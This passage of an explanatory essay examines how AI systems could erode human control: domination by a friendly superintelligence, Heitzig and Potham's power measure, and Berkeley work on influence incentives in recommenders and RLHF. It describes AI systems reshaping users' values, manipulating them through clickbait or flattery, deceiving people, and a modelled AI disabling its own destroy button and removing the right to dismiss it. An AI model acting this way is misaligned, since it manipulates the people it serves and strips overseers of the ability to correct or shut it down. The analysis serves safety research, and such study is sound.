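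The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the idea to an AI that is far more intelligent than people and friendly towards them. Whether it dominates people depends on its power, however friendly its motives. If it could defeat any attempt to restrain it, people would keep their freedom only as long as it wanted them to, much as a pet can roam the house because its owner is kind. Even if the AI consulted people first, they would still need a way to stop it if its reasons didn't convince them. Sparrow concludes that even a friendly superintelligence would be our master, and that people who take the prospect seriously have strong reason to stop the research leading to it.

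Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, agrees that this kind of domination, in which the power goes unused, is likely if AI systems become capable enough and gain control of armies and economies. He notes an exception, in which AI systems that care about people build institutions to limit what other AI systems can do to people. He also acknowledges that some philosophers will deny that unused power disempowers anyone.

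Suppose that domination, here living under the AI's power, lowers Ana's total by d a year, whether or not she minds. Leaving her alone gives 50 − d, overriding her gives 38 − d, and reshaping her first gives 54 − d. The order hasn't changed, because the AI has the power in all three cases. The loss affects the AI's decision only if it can also give up the power, for instance by letting Ana dismiss it for good. That would give her 50, which is better than reshaping her if d is above 4. So Sparrow's argument is mainly a reason not to build such an AI, or to build one that people can stop. It offers much less guidance on how an AI that already has the power should use it.

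Bales distinguishes domination, which he limits to illegitimate power over people, from two other ways AI could disempower them. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the ability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful activities. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Ana isn't obviously incapacitated, since she is healthy and has her friends. One person doesn't disenfranchise humanity by handing over her pension, but eight billion people might by handing over everything, even if each of them were content. Bales adds that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe, which he doesn't count as disenfranchisement but thinks raises similar issues. He mostly leaves open how bad any of these losses would be.

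### Losses that nobody minds

A defender of premise 2 can reply that a loss has to be a loss to someone. If nobody minds it, now or later, it is hard to say who is worse off.

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) consider the related reply that living things have often traded abilities for safety. Single cells did so when they joined into larger organisms, and people give up the liberty to shout "fire" in a crowded theatre to live among others. Mitelut and colleagues partly agree, but they ask who would have the authority to make such a trade for humanity, and whether handing nearly everything to an AI could ever be safe. These are serious worries about authority and risk, but neither shows that a safe and properly authorised loss of control would be bad for the people who no longer had it.

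The reply doesn't quite cover Ana, who minded very much at the start, because setting aside her earlier objection also requires premise 4. Tom is a cleaner case, having been a servant in a wealthy household since he was a boy. The law lets his employer decide where he lives and whom he marries. The employer has never used this power, and Tom has never wished for a different life.

Tom's position troubles us partly because it is risky. If there is a 2% chance each year that a cruel heir takes over, and this would lower Tom's welfare by 500, his position lowers his welfare by 10 a year on average. Premise 2 already allows for that, because Tom would mind the cruelty. So suppose the employer and every heir are certain to be kind. Pettit would say that Tom is still dominated. A law that gives one man this power over another does seem wrong, but it is much harder to identify anything missing from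 Tom's life. The wrong may lie in how the two men stand towards each other, and not in Tom's welfare. In that case the example casts doubt on premise 1 rather than premise 2, because an AI that considers only welfare would overlook the wrong.

Mira has disliked making decisions for as long as she can remember, and nobody made her that way. Like Ana, she would get 50 from her own choices and 58 from the AI's, but her attachment to control is only 1, so she asks the AI to take over and gets 57. If losing control took a further 10 from everyone, as it might on an objective list theory that includes autonomy, she would get 47, and an AI that counted this loss would refuse her request for her own good. The same 10 would protect Ana, because reshaping her would then give 44 instead of 54. So if control has a fixed value high enough to protect Ana, the AI will be paternalistic towards Mira.

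Pettit's view handles Mira's case better. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but does not disempower them, because they consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Mira's arrangement is similar if she can dismiss the AI whenever she likes, but not if she gives up control irrevocably. John Stuart Mill thought that people should not be able to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that was the reason for respecting their choice.

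But the AI could give the reshaped Ana the same right to dismiss it. She would hardly want to use it, and Mira doesn't want to use hers either. Such a right restrains the AI only if someone might use it, and the AI has made that less likely by changing Ana. The two women differ in how they came to care so little about control, so their cases are the same under any account of control that ignores their histories.

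### Doing as people ask while their control declines

An AI can also reduce people's control unintentionally and without disobeying them. Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI designed to do what people intend will tend to change those intentions, because simpler and more predictable goals are easier to meet. They don't expect people to notice, because people can feel in control when they aren't.

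A simulation illustrates this with a person who chooses 10,000 times among four options that are equally rewarding in the long run. How much she values each option drifts at random, and she keeps choosing all four. The simulation then adds an AI that recommends whichever option it expects her to value most. Its influence also raises how much she values that option, by only 1/200 of the size of the random drift. Over time she settles on a single option. An AI that knows only her starting values also narrows her choices, but less.

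The simulated person also collects more reward with the AI than without it, so she is better off by the values she has at each time, as Ana is. This result partly follows from the assumption that each recommendation makes an option more attractive. The AI never removes an option, but the person stops wanting the other three, so this counts as a loss of control only if keeping an option matters even when she no longer wants it.

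Mitelut and colleagues' remedy is to score people's agency separately from the AI's other objectives. Each goal open to a person gets a value based on how much it would contribute to her long-term well-being and how able she is to reach it. If an action lowers that value, the formula multiplies the lowered value by a penalty factor. Suppose Ana has two goals worth 10 each, and an action would change them to 14 and 8. A plain sum rises from 20 to 22. With a penalty factor of 0.2, the new score is 14 + 0.2 × 8 = 15.6, so the action counts as a loss. This stops the AI from offsetting a loss in one goal with a gain in another, but someone still has to decide how much each goal contributes to Ana's well-being. If the values depend on her current wishes, the AI can change them by changing what she wants.

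Training AI systems on what people approve of may not protect their control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines preference models, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers generated increasing numbers of candidate answers and selected the one the model rated highest. This was sometimes an answer with the potential to disempower the user, even when others without that potential were available, possibly because people themselves favour such answers in the short term. The AI grader that labelled answers for this potential was not fully reliable. It sometimes judged identical advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best".

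### Measuring what people could do

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose an AI that increases human power directly and never tries to find out what anyone wants. They think people's goals change too much, and are too hard to infer from behaviour, to serve as a target.

Their measure starts from a wide range of goals that a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which Ana lives by the sea. For each goal, the AI estimates the chance that Ana would reach it if it were her goal, allowing for her habits and mistakes, social norms, and other people's likely behavior. It squares these chances and adds them up. Her power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the sum, so she has 1 bit if she can choose between two guaranteed outcomes and 2 bits if she can choose among four.

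Squaring the chances gives more weight to reliable outcomes. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, or 1 bit. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, she can reach any of four outcomes with a chance of one half. The sum is then 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits.

To combine people's sums, the AI divides 1 by each person's sum and tries to keep the total of these fractions low. If Ana and Tom each have one choice between two certain outcomes, the total is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Taking away Ana's choice raises her fraction to 1, and no gain for Tom can bring the total back down to 1. The protection weakens as the number of people grows. With three people, the total starts at 1.5, and the AI could take away Ana's last choice if each of the others went from 1 bit to more than 2 bits. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving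 AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a similar measure from axioms and shows how a stronger aversion to inequality protects a person's last choice against gains to larger groups.

The 2025 measure also favours power that stays fairly even over time. The AI maximises it only *softly*, usually picking high-scoring actions but not always the highest, in case the measure leaves out something important about power.

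Heitzig and Potham work out how such an AI would behave in simple situations. It would offer people many options, but not so many that they choose badly. It would make binding commitments so that people could predict its behavior, and it would ask for confirmation before carrying out an order it couldn't reverse. In a small simulated grid, a locked door separated a person from a goal that the AI didn't know about. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The result is encouraging, but the test was very small, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the approach and for trials with real people.

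### Whether the measure closes the loophole

Suppose Ana has only two possible goals, to run her own affairs and to have a well-managed life. If the AI never takes over, she is certain to achieve the first and has a 60% chance of achieving the second.

| What the AI does | Chance of running her own affairs | Chance of a well-managed life | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
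| Never takes over | 1 | 0.6 | 1.36 | 0.44 |
| Takes over for good | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Takes over only while she wants it to | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The table doesn't include Ana's actual wishes. Taking over for good scores 0 bits no matter how content she is, so the AI no longer has the incentive it had in the original argument to weaken her attachment to control.

But it doesn't give the AI a reason to leave Ana's values alone. If she stops wanting to run her affairs but still could, her score stays at 1 bit. This matters if the measure is only a constraint on some other objective. One option Heitzig and Potham suggest is an AI that assists a particular person as long as human power doesn't fall in the long run. If assisting Ana meant maximising her welfare, the AI could reshape her, leave her free to dismiss it, and get its 54 without breaking the constraint. *Constructive Alignment* points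 out that we can't judge people's power by external states alone, because an AI also affects how their beliefs and preferences develop. The possible goals would therefore have to include inner ones, such as still caring next year about running one's own life.

The measure also creates some incentives to change people. It is based on what they would achieve given their habits and mistakes, so a drug that made Ana coldly efficient at pursuing any goal would raise her score. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them all able to do less. For example, it might exaggerate to two neighbours how fiercely each would retaliate if the other drained their shared well. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty to discourage such deception.

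The measure depends heavily on the list of possible goals. If each option counts as a separate goal, a choice of 64 wallpapers is worth 6 bits and a choice of 8 careers only 3. The 2026 paper acknowledges that the list can be distorted or manipulated, and considers treating every possible state of the world as a goal. That leaves less for a designer to manipulate, but a detailed model of the world would still include many states that differ only in details like wallpaper. The 2025 paper had called single states too specific to be plausible goals.

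Pettit would have a different complaint, that the AI in the 2026 paper's analysis would still be people's master, even if they could do far more than they can now. It usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. In one numerical example, it keeps the pause button working only if the chance that someone presses it at each step is below about 1 in 11. So people couldn't get rid of the AI, and it would decide when they could pause it.

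### People who want less control

The table's scores work in Mira's favor as long as she is happy to remain able to take back control. An AI that takes over only while she wants it to scores highest, and she gets the well-managed life she asked for. If she would rather give up control for good, the AI still has a reason to let her take it back, which seems a small imposition.

For some people, though, having the option is the problem. A gambler may want to lose access to his betting account. The AI has some reason to help him, because his losses would reduce what he can do later. A woman who wants to take lifelong religious vows is harder for it to accommodate, because she wants to give up many options and expects nothing in return that counts as power under the measure. The AI would probably ask her to confirm and then delay. In a simplified case with two possible orders, Heitzig and Potham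 show that it eventually obeys, since an order that never takes effect gives a person no power. But a vow that rules out most of her other possible goals could remove far more bits of power than it adds.

They also suggest a middle way, in which the AI estimates what people actually want and gives those goals more weight. This would help Mira and the woman taking vows, but it can bring back the incentive to reshape Ana. Suppose the AI can't offer a way out, and it gives a weight of 0.8 to Ana's running her own affairs and 0.2 to her having a well-managed life. Never taking over scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.872, and taking over scores 0.2. If the AI can reshape her until the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, taking over scores 0.9. An AI that scores the future by the goals it expects her to have at that time would therefore reshape her and then take over. An AI that kept the original weights would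 leave her alone, but it would also lock those weights in.

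## How an optimiser comes to change preferences without being told to

Until now, Ana's AI has deliberately picked the option with the highest total. A much simpler system could change her values without having any model of them, if its developers trained it on a score that happens to rise when those values change.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a well-known warning about the algorithms that social media companies use to select what each user sees. These algorithms are typically designed to maximise the chance of a click. Russell argues that they do this better by changing users' preferences "so that they become more predictable" than by learning what users already like and showing it to them, because it is easier to find items that a predictable user will click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.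 In the passage that Murray quotes in *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell also remarks that these algorithms aren't particularly intelligent. They don't need to be, because an algorithm that tries many selections and repeats those that led to more clicks will also repeat the ones that worked by altering the user.

A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising and asks what evidence there is for it. The question is fair, since an argument that an algorithm would gain by changing people doesn't show that any algorithm has done so. But the argument explains how AI systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it, the possibility that worried Carroll and colleagues.

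The problem remains even if the AI assumes that preferences never change. *Heroin model*, another forum post, considers an AI that treats a person's preferences as a fixed historical fact and assumes that she always acts rationally on them. Suppose such an AI takes over Ana's decisions and she gradually stops objecting. It concludes that she never really wanted to make them herself. To anyone who knows that her values changed, though, it behaves as if it were manipulating her to make her values easier to satisfy.

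### A model in which values can change

Five researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Russell and Micah Carroll, built a mathematical model of the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They started from the *Markov decision process*, a standard way to describe an AI that acts step by step, and let the person's values change along with the rest of the world. Their version has five parts:

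- S, the set of states the outside world can be in;
- Θ, the set of *cognitive states* the person can be in, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- A, the set of actions the AI can take;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to cognitive state θ′ if the AI takes action a when they are in s and θ;
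- R_θ(s, a, s′), the *reward function* for each θ, which gives a number to taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, as the person would judge it in cognitive state θ.

An ordinary Markov decision process has a single reward function R, so it cannot represent someone who changes her mind about what she wants. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the *horizon* H is the number of future steps over which the AI adds up reward.

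A policy is optimal by a given θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. If no single policy is optimal by every reward function she could come to have, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*. Ana's situation is ambiguous because the best policy is to leave her alone by her original values, but to take over by her reshaped ones. "The best policy" is therefore undefined until someone decides which of her reward functions scores which step.

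The Berkeley researchers define influence against a baseline, which is how the person's cognitive states would develop if the AI always did nothing. A policy influences her if it changes the probabilities of the courses those states could take, relative to this baseline. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy under it influences her.

This definition doesn't require planning or intention. Suppose developers reward an AI only for acting as randomly as possible. That objective doesn't involve people's preferences, but if random behaviour happens to change those preferences, every optimal policy will change them, and the definition counts this as an influence incentive. Earlier definitions covered only cases where the system could gain by controlling people's preferences, and treated the rest as accidental side effects. The broader definition suits Ana's problem better,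 because it matters little to her whether the AI changed her values on purpose.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example is about a man named Bob. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or do nothing, which lets him keep his original values or return to them. By his original values, doing nothing is worth 10 a step and showing him conspiracy theories is worth −100, even while he believes them. By his values as a believer, showing him more is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth −100.

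Suppose the AI scores each step by the values Bob has when it happens. The first push scores −100 because he still has his original values, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Influencing Bob therefore scores lower than doing nothing over one or two steps, and higher over three or more.

| Steps | AI does nothing | AI influences Bob, by his values at each step | AI influences Bob, by his values at the end | AI influences Bob, by his original values |
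| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

The second column needs only one figure per row, because Bob's values never change if the AI does nothing.

Suppose developers train a system on thousands of people like Bob for ten steps each. In some runs, perhaps by chance, it will show the same person conspiracy theories repeatedly, and those runs will score far more than 100. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, so the system learns to change people's preferences, even though the developers asked only for a system that pleases people at each step.

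### Scoring each step by the values of the moment

The first way to score Bob's conversion is *real-time reward*. The AI maximises the expected sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) over all steps t, where θt is the person's cognitive state at step t. This objective is attractive because the person living through each moment seems to be the right judge of it.

Developers can adopt real-time reward without noticing. When a recommender system learns from clicks, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so training the system to collect as many clicks as possible over time is close to using real-time reward. A designer might instead include the person's values, θ, in the description of the state and use a single reward function as usual. On the most natural reading, this also amounts to real-time reward.

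The Berkeley researchers also imagine a person and a robot cooking soup together in a video game. Each soup needs three onion deliveries and one plate delivery, and the person comes to enjoy whichever job she does. A soup gives her 1 point of enjoyment on top of the game's score if she enjoys only plates, and 3 if she enjoys only onions. The robot can therefore raise her total by blocking the plates until she gives up and carries onions. On a scale from 0 (she enjoys only plates) to 1 (she enjoys only onions), she moves from 0 to 0.5 after one onion and to 0.875 after three. The robot has done to her roughly what the forms and phone queues did to Ana, even though its objective contains only her own rewards.

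Real-time reward can favour influence even when doing nothing is better by both the person's old and new values. Suppose doing nothing is worth 5 and influencing her is worth 0 by her first values, and they are worth 25 and 20 by her second. She prefers to be left alone by a margin of 5 either way, and she returns to her first values whenever the AI does nothing. Over three steps, each scored by the values she holds at the time, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI gains only because her second values assign higher numbers to both actions. There is no normative ambiguity here, so an AI could avoid the influence by following the policy that is best under all her reward functions, which is to do nothing.

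A defender of real-time reward could reply that Bob is better off at 800 than at 100, if those figures are correct. That requires adding up rewards from different times and treating 100 by his new values as equal to 100 by his old ones. Philosophers and economists dispute both steps. The defender might also say that the figures must be wrong, because someone who dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist would dread ten steps of it more than three. If Bob's objection to the first push were 1,000 instead of 100, influencing him for ten steps would score −100, so the AI would leave him alone.

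But if the original Bob may raise his figures to get his way, the other Bob may too. If he assigns 300 to each later push, influence scores 1,700 and wins again. The original Bob would then have to raise his objection further, and this could go on indefinitely. The Berkeley researchers compare this to strategic voting. Their reply seems right about the numbers, but it leaves open whether the two Bobs deserve an equal say, which premise 4 assumes.

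### Why enough time makes influence pay

Bob's figures are invented, but the paper's first theorem describes a whole class of cases in which real-time reward leads to influence.

The person has two possible reward functions, the number of possible states is finite, and chance plays no part. At some point that the AI can reach, one action permanently changes her from the first reward function to the second. If changing her lets the AI get a long-run average reward per step that is higher, by some fixed margin, than the best it could get without ever changing her, then over a long enough horizon every best policy under real-time reward changes her.

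The proof generalises the arithmetic of Bob's case. The AI takes the shortest route to the action that changes her, then behaves in the way that earns the higher average. Its losses along the way, including those from her objection to being changed, occur within a limited number of steps and add up to a fixed sum C. At every later step it gains the margin d, so after about C/d steps the gains have covered the loss, and the net gain keeps growing from then on.

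The theorem's condition doesn't include Ana's objection, because a stronger objection only lengthens the time the AI needs. If Ana lost 6,300 from the change instead of 63, the gains from reshaping her would take nine hundred years to outweigh the loss instead of nine, so an AI that looked forty years ahead would leave her alone. The theorem doesn't give the time needed in any particular case, and "eventually" may mean longer than anyone lives.

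It also doesn't apply to every change an AI could make. If a reshaped Ana would be harder to please, the AI would have no such reason to reshape her. The condition is that some set of values the AI can bring about earns more per step, which is much like premise 3 extended over time. The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since he recovers his original values if the AI stops, but the same reasoning applies because the AI can continue.

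### Scoring everything by the values at the end

*Final reward* scores every step by the values the person has at the end of the interaction. This has some appeal because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it gives the AI no initial penalty for influencing Bob. After a single step he is already a believer who approves of what the AI did, so influence scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10.

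In another of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. During training, the assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about their health leaves them more satisfied than endlessly encouraging them to eat vegetables. So it soothes her and helps her order fast food. In the end Alice is truly satisfied and endorses what it did, though it would have horrified her when she made the request.

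Developers of chatbots commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They ask people to compare finished answers, train a preference model on the comparisons, and then train the chatbot to write answers that this model scores highly. The raters judge each answer after it has already affected them. If it flattered them, sounded more authoritative than it should have, or left out something awkward, their judgement reflects that too. This resembles final reward, and the resemblance is closer if users rate a whole conversation at the end, because their ratings then reflect any changes the conversation has made to their preferences. Carroll reported in the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024) that training on users' thumbs-up ratings produced manipulative behaviour in rare cases.

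The Berkeley researchers claim only a resemblance here. To make ordinary chatbot training fit, they treat each small piece of text as a separate step and assume that raters approach every answer in the same initial frame of mind. They admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change. If a whole answer counts as one step, the training looks more like optimising an objective with a horizon of one. Raters are also often not the people who later use the chatbot, so the direct incentive is to influence the raters. A rater who thinks too well of an answer for a few minutes has changed much less than Ana has, but a chatbot that learned to produce this effect would presumably behave the same way with her.

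### Looking less far ahead

Since Bob was safe over one or two steps, one remedy is to shorten the horizon, which prevents some kinds of influence. If changing a person takes at least fifty steps, an AI trained over ten can never do it or learn that it would increase its reward. Even when the AI can change someone quickly, as with Bob, it may not have time to recover the initial loss.

Other kinds of influence raise the system's score immediately. Suppose a news site scores 2 points for showing a trusting reader an ordinary article and 3 for showing her clickbait, a headline that promises more than the article contains. After one piece of clickbait she becomes permanently disillusioned, and from then on ordinary articles score 1 point and clickbait scores nothing. A system that considers only the next article chooses clickbait. Over ten articles it scores 3 + 9 = 12 points, whereas showing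 only ordinary articles would have scored 20. A system that considered just the next two articles each time would never show her clickbait.

So a short horizon removes the incentive to convert Bob but keeps the incentive to mislead the reader. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reports that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may let a system discover how to make viewing addictive, which it could never have learned from single clicks. The paper presents this case as hypothetical and notes that it is still unclear whether current recommender systems discover harmful strategies that take a long time to work.

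The right horizon can also be hard to find by testing. In one of the paper's worked examples, doing nothing earns 1 a step. Influencing the person loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the effect fades. Over five steps influence earns 4, less than the 5 from doing nothing. It is the better choice over six to fifteen steps, and worse again from sixteen. A developer who tested horizons of five and twenty would find no incentive to influence the person and might conclude that ten was safe.

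A system that picks one video at a time can also learn to act as if it were planning for a whole session. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each recommendation by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. Suppose the company deploys the system, records how long people watch after each recommendation, retrains it on those records and deploys it again. Each round improves the predictions of what a video leads to later, given how the system itself will go on to behave. The Berkeley researchers show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this process produces the same behaviour as training over the whole session. Real systems may never reach that point, because they predict imperfectly and their users change for other reasons. But the score a system predicts is probably a better measure of its effective horizon than the number of choices it makes at once.

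### What the model leaves out

In the model, people's possible reward functions and the ways the AI's actions change them are given. In practice, developers would have to learn both from what people do and say, and current methods don't separate preferences from mistakes, moods and beliefs. Someone who refuses a second breakfast just after her first would seem to have changed her values. If Ana changes her pension because the AI told her about the fees, that may also look like a new reward function, although we earlier counted it as informing her, not reshaping her.

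"Doing nothing" is also less clear than the definition of influence requires, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In the clickbait example, the Berkeley researchers treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it. They call this somewhat arbitrary. They built their examples to show that each objective can fail, and one case is enough for that, so the examples aren't evidence of how often real systems meet such situations.

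We can see the most serious omission by changing Bob's story but keeping his numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When she is tired, she values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energised, she values nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Over three steps, nudging her earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, as with Bob.

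The two cases have the same states, actions, probabilities and rewards, so any objective that uses only these will lead to the same policy for both, even though many people would want the AI to nudge Diana towards exercise but leave Bob alone. If outcomes are scored by the values each person holds at each step, or by those they hold at the end, the AI will nudge Diana and also convert Bob. If outcomes are scored by the values each person held at the start, it will leave both alone. Anyone who thinks the cases differ has to appeal to something else, perhaps that exercise is good for people, or that Bob's new beliefs are false.

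A fuller model might distinguish Bob from Diana, for instance by including what each of them wants to want in the future, which these reward functions express only indirectly. The Berkeley researchers accept that such an extension may help, but doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from people and quantify it. An AI with millions of users would need this information for each kind of change it might cause, including changes that nobody thought of when they wrote its objective.

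## Evidence that values, and the wish for control, can be shifted

The AI's choices are worth 8 more to Ana than her own, and changing her reduces that gain by 3, so premise 3 holds only if the AI can lower her attachment to control from 20 to below 5 and it stays that low for as long as the AI decides for her. Nobody has measured this attachment in units of welfare, but economists have found ways to measure it in money.

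### The price of deciding for oneself

People usually have several reasons to keep a decision, such as thinking they would choose better or distrusting whoever would choose instead. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, isolated the wish to decide for its own sake. In their experiment, one participant could either choose a project and the effort to put into it, or let a second participant choose both. More effort made success more likely but cost more. The first participant stated the minimum effort she would require from the second to hand over the decision. At that level, she should have been indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

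Keeping the decision and handing it over then each amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. Later, the same participants priced the two lotteries with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about money would have priced them equally, but participants priced the lottery from handing over about 17% higher on average. They had therefore demanded compensation for giving up the decision. A large majority of participants valued the decision in this way.

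If we treat Ana's units like money, someone with this average premium who expected 50 from her own choices would want about 58.4 from the AI's choices before giving up control. The AI offers 58, so she would barely keep control. Ana minds losing control more than twice as much as this person does. The comparison is loose because the participants voluntarily handed over single decisions about modest sums. People would probably mind more if someone overrode their decisions about work, money and health.

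Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, used a different method that also removes any practical benefit of choosing. Most participants still preferred to choose, but a substantial minority preferred not to, as Mira does. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, studied large samples of the general population in nine countries and found that the preference for choosing was widespread, but much stronger in some countries than in others. Within countries, it was stronger among people who highly value self-reliance and personal identity.

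These differences suggest that upbringing or institutions help shape the wish for control. They don't show whether anyone could change one adult's wish for control by a similar amount within a few years.

The wish for control may also depend on who would take over. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants could delegate decisions to an AI or to another person. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. If Ana also minded less when an AI made the decision, her attachment would start below 20 and the AI would have less of it to remove.

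People seem more willing to hand over work than the final decision. In the survey reported in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants often wanted an AI to do much of a task while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a negotiation study, compared AI advisers with AI delegates that act on a person's behalf. People who preferred the adviser said they valued staying in control. The paper tentatively suggests that losing control of a decision may deter people from delegating even when doing so would earn them more.

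### Resisting a restriction, or making peace with it

Psychologists have two established theories about how people respond to losing a freedom, and they make opposite predictions. In one, people *rationalise* the loss, looking for the good in the restriction and coming to value the freedom less. In the other, they show *reactance*, resenting the restriction and valuing the freedom more. Overriding Ana would get easier each year if she rationalised and harder if she showed reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that people rationalise restrictions that are certain to take effect and resist those that might not.

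In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third also read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who thought the law was certain had a better opinion of lower limits, and students who thought it was only likely had a worse one.

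The difference came from the students who drove often, among whom the two effects had standardised coefficients of 0.41 and −0.40. Students who rarely drove showed neither effect, presumably because they had little to lose.

The students might have inferred that a law nobody was blocking must be a good one. To rule this out, the second study had 258 Americans read about a ban on phone use while driving, in either the United States or India. Both versions gave the same hints about whether a ban was sensible, but only the American ban would affect the readers. Participants then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them, and how much it would bother them if they couldn't. Those who read that an American ban was certain cared less about using a phone than those who read the Indian version. Those who read that an American ban might fail cared more, even when the chance of failure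 was "quite small".

The groups were small, with about 25 people each in the first study and 32 in the second. In the first, the reactance result for all students combined fell just short of statistical significance. Other researchers have had trouble producing reactance at all. In *Turning Restriction Into Change*, an experiment with about 110 people, two mandatory versions of an environmental scheme produced average reactance scores of 2.28 and 2.51, compared with 2.13 for a voluntary version. Neither difference was statistically significant.

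If the pattern is real, it creates a problem for protecting Ana by letting her dismiss the AI. That right makes the AI's control uncertain, which should keep her attachment high. Suppose it raises her yearly loss from 20 to 30. The AI's choices are then worth only 28 to her, so the AI will leave her alone. But if the AI makes its control look permanent, she may come to accept it. An AI that scores each year by her values at the time therefore has a reason to take away her right to dismiss it, or to let her think it has done so.

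Laurin and colleagues add that people may not rationalise a restriction that is too sudden or abhorrent, even if it is certain. They imagine the American government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. An AI that took over Ana's work, money and health in one day would be more like this than like a phone ban, so it might do better to take over slowly.

It might also do better to avoid attention. *Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay, Proudfoot and Fitzsimons, 2013) reports that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. The AI that wears Ana down with forms and phone queues keeps her in roughly the second condition.

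### Before and after a rule takes effect

Reading about a law for a few minutes is very different from living under one, so Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, compared people's responses just before and just after each of three real changes took effect.

Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents before the city's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles began, and 50 in the following week. The later group had a better opinion of the ban. The groups were small and made up of different people, so this is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind.

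The second was Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers first estimated how much of their smoking they did in various places, then answered a follow-up survey just before or just after the ban began. The 127 who answered before the ban gave much the same estimates as they had at first, but the 121 who answered after it said they had done less of their smoking in the places it covered. They seem to have adjusted their memories so that the ban would feel like a smaller loss.

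Laurin preregistered the design and analysis of the third study, in which 621 Americans gave their opinion of Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. After the inauguration, participants were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive as more negative. Opinions improved even among people who had preferred another candidate and among those who thought he had performed badly at the inauguration.

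People therefore seem to start accepting a new situation within days, much faster than in the example where Ana took about four years to get used to the AI. But these studies give no reason to expect her objection to shrink to a twentieth of its size. They also measured opinions about a ban or a president, or memories of smoking, and none measured whether people had become less keen to make such decisions themselves. A smoker can decide that he never cared much for smoking on patios and still resent other people making rules for him. Similarly, Ana might stop caring which pension she has but still mind that the AI chose it.

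### Systems that learned to exploit their influence

The theory of influence incentives predicts that a system trained on people's reactions may learn to change those people. Researchers first tested this on simulated users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built a simple game in which a learning program could give up some reward now to get more at the next step. They rewarded the program only for the current step, so it had no apparent reason to accept less now.

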